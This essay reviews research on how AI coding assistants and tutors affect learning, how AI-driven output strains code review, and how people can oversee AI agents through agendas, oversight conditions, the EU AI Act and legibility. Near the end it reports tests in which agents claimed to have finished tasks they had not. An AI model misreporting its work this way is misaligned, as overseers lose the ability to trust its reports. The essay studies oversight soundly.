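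Shen and Tamkin think that developers learned debugging by getting things wrong. The median number of errors was three for developers without the assistant and one for those with it. Many of the extra errors, such as forgetting to use "await", involved Trio concepts that the quiz also covered. This explanation is likely, but the experiment can't confirm it because the researchers didn't vary the number of errors separately from the assistant's help.

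The developers with the assistant seem to have had some idea of what they were missing, even though people often overrate their comprehension, as studies of how well people understand zips and can openers found. They rated their own learning lower than the other developers rated theirs. One wrote of having become "lazy" and of reading the introduction to Trio less closely than usual.

### Six ways of using the same assistant

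Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the developers at work and sorted those with the assistant into six groups.

| What the developers did | Number | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the assistant write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to check or fix their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
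| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The 12 developers in the first three rows averaged about 33%, and the 12 in the last three averaged about 69%, slightly more than people who had no assistant. So using the assistant didn't necessarily prevent learning. But the developers chose how to use it, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or able to begin with. The highest score, in the last row, comes from only two people.

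Developers who retyped the assistant's code took longer than those who pasted it and scored about the same on the quiz, so the extra typing doesn't seem to have helped them learn. If anything in the table protected learning, it was probably the effort to understand the code.

Buschmeier and colleagues predicted that someone who gets programs to run by copying commands and asking for help would eventually stop making progress. The people in the first row got both programs running in under 20 minutes and had learned little about Trio, which fits the first half of the prediction. The tasks were too short and easy to test whether their progress would stop. The people in the third row, who kept asking for repairs, were the slowest of all, which may be a hint of that.

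### Help that makes people think

Schoolchildren can lose out in the same way. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave some high school students one of two GPT-4 mathematics tutors, while others practised without AI. Nearly a thousand students took part, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. One tutor, GPT Base, worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The other, GPT Tutor, had safeguards and led students through the reasoning step by step.

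Live in the Future, a website that summarises the results, reports that practice scores were 48% higher with GPT Base than without AI, and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. In a later exam without AI, students who had used GPT Base got grades 17% lower than students who had practised without AI. Students who had used GPT Tutor did about as well as those who had practised without AI. The 17% is a proportion of the other students' grades, and by the same measure the developers with an assistant did about 25% worse.

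Students' scores when practising with help are therefore a poor guide to what they can do without it. GPT Tutor's safeguards largely prevented the harm, but students who had more than doubled their practice scores did no better in the exam. Hamsa Bastani told Knowledge at Wharton that she also worries students who rely on these tools won't learn the skills they need to use them well. A student who can't do the algebra, for example, will find it hard to notice when the tutor gets it wrong.

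In *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2024) compared an AI tutor they had designed with classroom teaching. Over two weeks, 194 physics students at Harvard studied surface tension and fluid flow, taking one lesson with the tutor and the other in a class where students worked on problems together and an experienced instructor gave feedback. They learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time. The broadcaster KQED reports that the researchers gave the tutor the teacher's feedback notes for the class and told it to encourage students to try a problem before it revealed the answer.

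The school experiment by Bastani and colleagues compared practice with AI to practice without it, while the university experiment by Kestin and colleagues compared one carefully planned lesson to another. A student who does better with a good tutor than in a good class might still do worse with ordinary ChatGPT than alone, and Kestin and colleagues warn against using ChatGPT without guidance. Two lessons at Harvard are also a narrow basis for predicting how other students would do.

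An assistant without special safeguards doesn't always do harm. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took supervised tests. Access to an assistant raised their later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained after a week. The people who gained had mainly asked the assistant for explanations, while those who had it generate text lost their gains when it was no longer available. The same paper describes trials with 1,222 participants in which assistance lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mostly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

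These results agree with the table of developers but share its weakness, since the participants chose what to ask. The experiment by Bastani and colleagues gives better evidence that the kind of help matters, because the students did not choose which of the two tutors they used.

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues trained a program to choose what kind of help to give a person making decisions with AI. The program learned from records of earlier decisions that people had made with AI. For each new decision, it could use the person's skill, her knowledge of the concept involved, her "need for cognition" (roughly, how much she likes thinking hard), and the AI's uncertainty. It then gave her no help, a recommendation, an explanation, or help only if she asked for it. The researchers could reward the program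 for the accuracy of the decision, for how much the person learned, or for both.

The best kind of help depended on the goal. An earlier version, *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), found that the program withheld help more often when it optimized for accuracy than when it optimized for learning. This is partly because a wrong recommendation is worse than none. When the program optimized for both, it treated people who like thinking hard much as it did when optimizing for accuracy alone, and treated everyone else much as it did when optimizing for learning alone. Harvard's engineering school (SEAS) reports that in many cases the person and the AI did better together than either did alone.

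This work was not about programming, and rewarding a coding assistant in this way would be harder, because a program can check immediately whether a decision was accurate, but a developer may not need what she learned about Trio for another six months. Still, the work is evidence against the assumption that an assistant can't both be useful now and leave people more capable later.

### Reviewing twice as many changes

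At software companies, colleagues usually review each code change before it becomes part of the product, which gives the company a second chance to find out whether anybody understands the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened to review at a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026.

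The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer proposed 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers had not simply cut their work into smaller pieces. AI probably did not cause the whole increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, allowed for trends that affected everybody, and estimated that AI raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. Other methods gave smaller estimates. The company paid for as much AI as its developers wanted, so most companies should expect a smaller increase.

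Reviewers could not keep up because the total number of changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times.

| Share of changes that received | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a comment written by a person | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

The shift is larger in absolute numbers than in percentages. For every 100 code changes the company handled before, about 11 had no human reviewer. It now handles about 310, and roughly 99 of them have none. These figures are approximate, since the shares and the growth in volume may not start from exactly the same months. People comment on more changes than they used to, perhaps 65 instead of 39, but the number of changes that nobody discusses has grown much faster.

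A review can establish that code works and spread knowledge of the code to a second person. The evidence on whether the code works is fairly reassuring. The share of changes that undo an earlier one fell slightly, and developers who had submitted AI-written code were not disproportionately busy fixing bugs afterwards. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they admit that their measures would miss many defects and hard-to-maintain code.

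The second purpose has probably suffered more. An automated reviewer may catch a missing "await", but no person learns anything about the program when it does. A silent approval is hard to interpret, since the reviewer might have fully understood the change and had nothing to add, or might only have glanced at it. About half of all changes got a silent approval both before and after, but the typical reviewer gave roughly twice as many a month afterward.

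In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of the developers surveyed used AI to understand what they were reviewing or to guide their review. AI may well help reviewers understand the code if they use it as the high-scoring developers used their assistant. But a reviewer who reads only a fluent summary is relying on the summary to include any problems.

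Results from open-source projects, where anybody may propose a change, are mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes made by people working with AI closed without any explicit review. But *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for code written by people. When reviewers do look at AI-written code, they may examine it more closely.

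### Working at a higher level

Programmers can fairly reply to these worries that they have always built on things they do not understand. Few could follow the machine instructions that a compiler produces from their programs, and most people who use Trio have never read its code. Anscombe's man can fill a cistern intentionally without knowing how a pump raises water. In the same way, a programmer who tells an assistant to add a timer adds one intentionally, even if she has never heard of "await". Her action is intentional under the broader description "adding a timer", while the narrower descriptions of how the code does this are left to the machine.

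In a newsletter, Ball quotes a programmer who used AI agents to translate a project from C++ into Rust. The programmer chose which parts to translate, which to do first and what sort of Rust code to aim for, then gave the agents hundreds of small instructions. Although a machine did the typing, there is little reason to doubt that the programmer acted intentionally and had reasons they could assess and revise. Developers interviewed for *The Evolution of Information Seeking in Software Development* (2024) had already compared AI to calculators, though many also worried about relying on it too much.

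The reply is right about intention, and the experiment with Trio does not count against it. Developers who had the assistant write everything knew that they were making a timer, and they made one. The quiz tested their knowledge of narrower descriptions of what they were doing, which by the reply's argument they didn't need. Most developers in both groups would have done badly on a quiz about machine instructions, but nobody would have concluded from this that they couldn't program.

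However, an assistant decides more than a compiler does, because the programmer's code settles what the compiled program has to do, while an English request leaves far more open. If she asks for a function that retrieves customers' records and copes with missing ones, she hasn't said whether one missing record should stop the search for the others. The assistant has to choose, and she won't know there was a choice unless she reads the code or tests that case. If she does neither and the code stops at the first missing record, she has retrieved the records intentionally but hasn't intentionally abandoned the search. Better assistants will make fewer mistakes, but stopping the search may not be a mistake, just a decision that somebody might have wanted to make.

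Libraries are a closer comparison, since a library's authors also make decisions that its users never hear about. But those authors can explain their decisions, and thousands of users find the faults. By contrast, possibly nobody has read the code that an assistant wrote for one company this morning. A programmer who relies on a library such as Trio defers to people who understand it, while one who relies on the assistant's code might have nobody to ask except another assistant. Code written by people can have the same problem. Plenty of companies depend on old code whose authors left years ago, and they tend to be nervous about changing it.

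The figures from He and colleagues give the reply some support. At the company they describe, AI wrote about 90% of the changes, and people commented on a fifth of them. If programmers needed to understand every change in detail to ship working software, the company should have had to undo more changes.

### Knowing what to build next

In *Understanding is the new bottleneck*, Litt (2026), a design engineer at the software company Notion, accepts much of the reply but still thinks that programmers should understand the code their agents write. Litt distinguishes understanding in order to verify from understanding in order to participate. Verifying means deciding whether the agent's work is correct. Agents are getting better at doing this themselves, so verification alone would give people less and less reason to understand code. But a project consists of many rounds of work, and somebody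 has to think of what to do next. Litt argues that people get such ideas partly from understanding the system, and that without "a rich set of concepts" they can contribute less.

The missing records show how this might happen. In Trio, if one of several tasks fails and nothing handles the failure, the rest stop too. A programmer who knows this may realise that she could let the other searches finish and give the customer a list of the gaps. If she knows only that the function works, she is less likely to think of this. *Programming as Theory Building (and What 2026 Might Demand)* (carsten-j, 2025) summarises a related view held by the computer scientist Peter Naur. Naur thought that programming is mainly building a theory of how a system works, and that the most important knowledge of the system is in the minds of the people who made it.

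Litt's argument is plausible, but the idea of listing the gaps could equally come from a customer who complained about an incomplete report, or from a manager who has never seen the code. Understanding the system seems more useful for seeing what it could easily do than for knowing what people want from it. The argument also leaves open how detailed that understanding has to be. A programmer can understand how records move through a system without knowing every line, so Litt and the defender of higher levels may disagree only about how much detail a programmer needs.

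None of the experiments tests this argument directly. Shen and Tamkin measured some of the knowledge that ideas might come from, including what happens when a task in Trio fails, and found that people with the assistant had less of it. But the researchers did not ask anyone to suggest an improvement. At the company that doubled its output, He and colleagues found that developers who had used AI heavily by April 2026 were adding about twice as many features as before, but could not tell who had thought of these features or whether the features were any good.

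When Claude wrote a script to move Litt's website to a new framework, all he could say after reading it was "I guess that looks about right." He then had Claude build a control panel that let him carry out the move himself, one step at a time, with the old and new sites side by side. He says this taught him about as much as moving the site by hand would have, and much faster. He also has an agent write an explanation of each code change, starting with the background and ending with five questions, and he won't send the code to anyone until he can answer them.

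Litt says the quiz keeps the work from getting ahead of his understanding, so it is meant to slow him down. At the company studied by He and colleagues, a developer who adopted Litt's rule would face two or three quizzes each day she worked, before reviewing anyone else's code. Each failed quiz would delay a change, and the company measured its progress by the number of changes that went through.

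## People who supervise AI agents

A programmer who tests herself on every change can keep up with an assistant because she decides when the next change goes out. Keeping up is harder with an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal by taking many steps on its own, such as searching files, sending messages and booking meetings. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine an agent that works as secretary to the head of a research group. It sorts her messages, answers routine ones, arranges meetings, turns down unimportant requests and passes on whatever needs her attention. It handles dozens of items an hour, from students, collaborators, journalists and administrators.

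The head would save very little time if she had to approve every action, but if she only checks overall results occasionally, she may discover a problem too late. Suppose the agent spends a week turning down meetings because she is busy, she doesn't know the person, or the topic is minor. Students tend to ask at short notice, so a disproportionate share of the refusals go to students who want supervision. Each refusal looks sensible on its own, but the head cares a great deal about her students and would never have agreed to the overall result.

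By Anscombe's test, the head intentionally turned down unimportant meetings but did not intentionally turn away her students, because she didn't know she was doing it. She is much like Anscombe's man who directs a project he cannot see.

### Saying beforehand what matters

Baum and colleagues propose that the head write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts work. The agenda states what the agent should achieve, what it may and may not do, which considerations should guide it when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must stop and ask her. She later reviews what the agent has done and revises the agenda.

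The considerations are the hardest part to write. Baum and colleagues distinguish proximal reasons, which are close to a particular action, from distal reasons, such as long-term plans and values. A self-driving car may respond to every reason to brake or change lanes and still ignore its passenger's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Similarly, the agent took into account that the head was busy on Tuesday but not that she was committed to her students. Many distal reasons come from a person's roles, and these reasons can conflict, as when a student needs urgent help on the day a report is due to the group's funder.

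The reasons in the agenda are defeasible, which means that further information can remove the support they give to a conclusion. In ordinary deduction, if the agent must decline all requests from journalists and this request is from a journalist, then it must decline, whatever else it finds out. Baum and colleagues suppose instead that the head may normally decline media requests she hasn't invited, and they give an exception. The first two rows below follow their example, and the third adds a complication.

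| What the agent learns | What it should do |
|---|---|
| A journalist asks for an interview that the head hasn't invited | Decline |
| The journalist is also an old collaborator of hers | Not simply decline |
| The article would discuss a manuscript the group hasn't published | Not agree either, but ask the head |

The original reason is still a good one for declining most interviews, but given the information in the second row, it no longer settles this case, because the head owes an old collaborator more than a form letter. The need to keep the manuscript confidential is then a reason against giving the interview. If the agent can't tell from the agenda which consideration is stronger, it should leave the decision to the head.

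The head could have added "unless the journalist is a collaborator" to her original reason if she had thought of it, so Baum and colleagues slightly overstate the point when they say that no fuller version could have dealt with this exception in advance. But the next journalist might be a former student, or might want to correct a mistake about her, and she can't list every such case. Aristotle thought people needed practical wisdom for much the same reason. Exceptions are also hard to list because the same fact can count for or against agreeing. Short notice is a reason to decline a routine meeting, but it may be a reason to agree when a student who never asks for help wants to meet this afternoon.

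The agent therefore has a difficult job under the proposal, because it has to notice that the journalist is the collaborator even if the only sign is an email from three years ago. Baum and colleagues cite research by Kilov and others, who found that language models did well on neatly presented moral problems but struggled to pick out the morally relevant facts from a noisy context.

The arrangement also demands a lot of the head. She has to state her own reasons, and she may not know what they are until the agent acts against them. By reading a week of refusals, she may discover a priority she had never thought to write down. She mostly needs to comprehend her own commitments and hardly needs to know how a language model works. If she then changes the agenda, she is assessing and revising her reasons, as meaningful agency requires. But Baum and colleagues concede that the arrangement will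 fail if nobody gives her the time and tools for this. They offer a philosophical account and no experiment, so it is not yet known whether people who write an agenda supervise agents better than people who write a short list of instructions.

### Four conditions of effective oversight

Even with a good agenda, a supervisor must be able to act when the agent departs from it. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a supervisor is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Oversight can fail if just one of these is missing.

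Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Suppose a woman supervising a factory robot sees that it is about to hit a colleague and presses the stop button, but the button is broken. Sterz and colleagues call such a button a pseudo-option, because it only seems to let her influence the robot. A supervisor can also have causal power without a stop button. If a system recommends which applicants a university should admit, it may be enough that the supervisor can disregard the recommendation.

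Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what could go wrong and what would prevent it. An admissions officer may be free to overrule the system and want to be fair, but not know that it reads a 1 from Germany, the best mark there, as the worst. She will then confirm the rejection of an excellent German applicant.

Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and carry it out. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind will inevitably wander. She may have a working button and know exactly what trouble looks like, but be distracted when it appears.

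A supervisor has fitting intentions if she wants to do her job. An admissions officer whose bonus depends on how many files she closes may notice a mistake and let it pass because correcting it would take an hour. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) accepts that designers may be unable to stop people with bad intentions, but suggests that more satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

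Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together enough to make someone morally responsible. So the officer who wants her bonus is to blame for the mistake she let pass, but the woman with the broken button is not to blame for her colleague's injury. Epistemic access includes comprehension and some enabledness, because the supervisor has to know what to do as well as what is happening. But a more detailed explanation of the robot would not help the woman while her button is broken.

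These conditions are more useful for diagnosing failures than for preventing them. According to Sterz and colleagues, a supervisor has enough knowledge if she knows enough to achieve her objectives, but people often learn how much they needed to know only after something has gone wrong. The condition about intentions should require only that she intends to prevent the accident, whatever her motive. If she stops the robot only because she is afraid of losing her job, she protects her colleague just as well as if she had acted out of kindness.

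The evidence on whether people can supervise AI systems well is mixed. Sterz and colleagues report that people sometimes catch a system's errors, but also accept wrong outputs and overrule correct ones. They point out the irony that, in many jobs supervising AI, organisations introduce a system because it makes fewer mistakes than people, then ask the same people to catch its mistakes.

### Article 14 and the tracing condition

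Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to Baum and colleagues, overseers must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The oversight must suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use.

Under the July 2026 amendment, Article 14 is due to apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The head's secretary agent would probably not count as high-risk, but an agent that sorted job applications probably would.

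Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed meaningful human control as a moral standard in 2018. Baum and colleagues explain that it has two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to change when the relevant human reasons change. The head can test this by writing in the agenda that students come before journalists and seeing whether the refusals change. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and to be in a suitable position to bear moral responsibility for what it does.

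| | Article 14 | Tracing condition |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to understand the system? | The people who oversee it in use | At least one person who designs or operates it |
| What else does it ask of them? | That they can interpret, override and stop the system | That they are in a position to bear moral responsibility |
| What kind of requirement is it? | A legal duty for high-risk systems | A moral condition on automated systems |

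Suppose the engineer who designed a recruitment agent understands it thoroughly and accepts responsibility for it, but the personnel officer who uses it has had no training and doesn't know how to stop it. The agent may meet the tracing condition, but the arrangement does not satisfy Article 14.

An organization can also satisfy a checklist based on Article 14 without putting anyone in a suitable position to bear responsibility. The personnel officer may have excellent training and a button that works, but her manager may expect her to check 500 applications in a morning. The tracing condition draws attention to that problem more directly than a list of features does. But a court might reach the same conclusion under Article 14, because the Act requires oversight to be effective.

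### Blame without control

This officer may become what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. Elish argued in 2019 that when an automated system fails, the blame may fall on a person who had little control over it, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. If a newspaper found that the recruitment agent had rejected everyone over 50, the company could point out that the officer had approved every rejection.

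Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, studied how responsible people feel when a system restricts their choices. Their 274 participants watched ten 40-second videos of a delivery drone. In each video, the drone got into difficulty and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving some participants with all six and others with four, two or one. In the tenth round, every action led to a crash.

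Participants with a single option made better decisions than the others. They also felt less responsible for crashes, and felt they had known less and had less to do with causing them. Accuracy and feelings of responsibility did not differ significantly among participants with two, four or six options. Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without making supervisors feel less responsible, as long as a meaningful choice remains. They warn against pseudo-choices, and give the option to reject every action as a likely example. Participants chose it in fewer than 2% of decisions, and it could not have helped the drone.

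The tenth round makes this conclusion less reassuring. Nobody could have saved the drone in that round, but participants with two or more options said afterwards that they felt more responsible than those with one did. They were partly right, since some of them had probably crashed drones earlier by choosing badly. Still, the result suggests that people may feel responsible because they appear to have a choice, and a company could create that appearance by adding a second useless button. The participants judged only themselves, after a simulation in which no real drone crashed, so the experiment can't show whom an employer or a court would blame, which matters more to someone in a moral crumple zone.

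Baum and colleagues try to avoid unfair blame by distinguishing blame from what they call answerability. The head of the research group owes her students an explanation for the refused meetings even if she did nothing wrong. She may be able to justify the refusals, or she may admit that the agenda was inadequate but show that she could not reasonably have foreseen the problem. She is open to blame only if she can do neither. If the software ignored an adequate agenda, its provider also has to answer, but the head still owes her students an explanation.

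The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can't be answerable for a harm they had no opportunity to foresee. Baum and colleagues reply that the head had an earlier opportunity to take precautions, when she wrote and revised the agenda. This is a good reply in her case, because she chose to use an agent and decided how it should work. It is less convincing for the personnel officer if her employer bought the agent and set its rules. It is fair to ask her what she noticed, but if she has to account for all 500 rejections, holding her answerable could amount to putting her in the moral crumple zone.

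### Judging a system nobody can see into

A supervisor may be unable to find out how a system reaches its outputs, either because there is too much to examine or because nobody knows what its parts mean. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) argues that she can still use the system responsibly if she has good judgement and at least a minimal understanding of what it does and what mistakes it might make. The paper compares her to an animal handler, who learns from subtle cues what her animal is likely to do.

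Most of Wood and Rebera's examples are military. A targeting system may correctly identify an enemy soldier as a lawful target but miss that he is bathing. A human who sees him may hesitate, even if she has no rule about bathing soldiers and was not looking for a reason to hold fire. Wood and Rebera think people can use the same sensitivity to notice when the system is reaching the limits of what it can do.

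Wood and Rebera also treat judgement as a resource that runs out. They say a commander should by default do without opaque systems. But if an enemy is about to open a second front and she would become too overloaded to decide well, she may hand over some tasks, such as intercepting incoming missiles or analysing intelligence. If she ends the day with plenty of judgement left, they say, she delegated unnecessarily. This doesn't follow, because a commander who sensibly prepares for an attack that never comes will also have judgement to spare. She may also struggle to tell how depleted her judgement is, since she has to use that judgement to find out.

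The comparison with an animal handler also has a limit. Wood and Rebera themselves point out that developers may retrain a system within months or even weeks. The person supervising it may then have to get to know it again, whereas a handler can work with the same dog for years.

Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, argues that some military agents leave human judgement with too little to do. She is concerned with agents, built on language models, that combine drone video, intercepted messages and patrol reports into a single picture of the battlefield. It is unclear how far armies already use agents in this way, but she expects them to. A commander might say that there could be a hostage in one of several trucks. The agent would then work out what to look for, which cameras to use, which reports to trust and when to consult a human. Her argument goes roughly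 like this:

1. International proposals for governing military AI require human judgement in decisions to use force.
2. To meet that requirement, human judgement must form a meaningful part of the explanation of why an attack happened.
3. The selection and interpretation of data are among the main reasons why an army attacks one target and not another.
4. When an agent selects and interprets the data, it takes over the decisions that matter most at this stage.
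5. So using agents for this purpose is incompatible with the requirement. (From 1, 2, 3 and 4.)

Although a human still approves the attack, Davidovic thinks this approval is little more than "window-dressing" when a commander bases it on an agent's selection of targets. Davidovic compares the commander to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man after a police officer tells her that he was near the scene of a murder and owned the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves he was somewhere else. We would explain the charge by what the officer left out, not by the prosecutor's signature.

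The example is a good one, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Davidovic's. The prosecutor's decision is still part of the explanation, since she could have asked whether the suspect had an alibi or refused to bring charges on such thin evidence. Commanders have always depended on analysts who leave things out, but they can question those analysts. Davidovic doubts that anybody could check an agent this way while it works, because it processes too much data too quickly and the checking would need another AI system. If Davidovic is right, commanders' main problem is that they can't find out what the agent left out.

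The two papers disagree most clearly about delegating intelligence analysis to an AI agent, which Wood and Rebera include among the commander's options. Davidovic has the better argument, because even a wise commander can't hesitate at the sight of a bathing soldier if the agent shows him to her only as a dot on a map. Wood and Rebera are more convincing about intercepting missiles, where the commander has fewer facts of this kind to miss and the outcome depends largely on when and where she decides to turn the system on.

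They still say that a commander who lacks a minimal understanding of a system should not use it. Davidovic considers a ban on these agents unrealistic. She recommends better testing and limits on how far removed human judgement may be from the result.

### What a readable record leaves out

The head of the research group may end up like the prosecutor if she reads only the agent's own summary of its week. AI researchers, companies and government institutes met in Singapore in May 2026, and the report that followed lists ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, including legibility. An agent is legible if its plans, choice of tools and reasoning steps are available in terms that both the people who run it and the outsiders affected by its actions can understand.

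Legibility requires more than auditability, which is the ability to reconstruct what the agent did. A log with 4,000 accurate entries might satisfy an auditor but be useless to a busy professor. Under this principle, developers should explain the agent's decisions as well as list its actions, and organisations that use agents should choose which important decisions the agent points out as it makes them. If the agent had told the head on Wednesday that it had refused 14 meetings, 11 of them with students, she could have stepped in before the end of the week.

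But a record can be easy to read and still be false. Baum and colleagues cite tests by Shapira and others in which agents reported completing a task when the computer system showed they had not. A language model's written reasoning also doesn't always match the process that produced its answer. The head therefore needs some evidence that doesn't come from the agent, such as her calendar or a conversation with a student.

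The record may also be accurate but incomplete. If a student gives up after two refusals, it shows nothing more about them. Even from a complete record, the head can't work out whether 11 refusals are too many, because that depends on what she owes her students. She needs normative judgement to decide that, and the agenda is only her latest attempt to write that judgement down.

She also has to keep paying attention. People who get one approval request after another tend to start approving without reading, and some of the silent approvals in code review may have happened this way. Experience doesn't necessarily make people careless, though. Anthropic found that experienced users of its agents let more actions through automatically than beginners did but also interrupted the agents more often, perhaps because they had learned when to check.

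Finally, a clear and truthful account of why the agent refused the student a meeting may not help her get one. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that people can contest an agent's actions only if an institution recognises their right to do so and they have the means to use it. The student also needs someone who is obliged to listen to her complaint, and a supervisor who has time to meet her.
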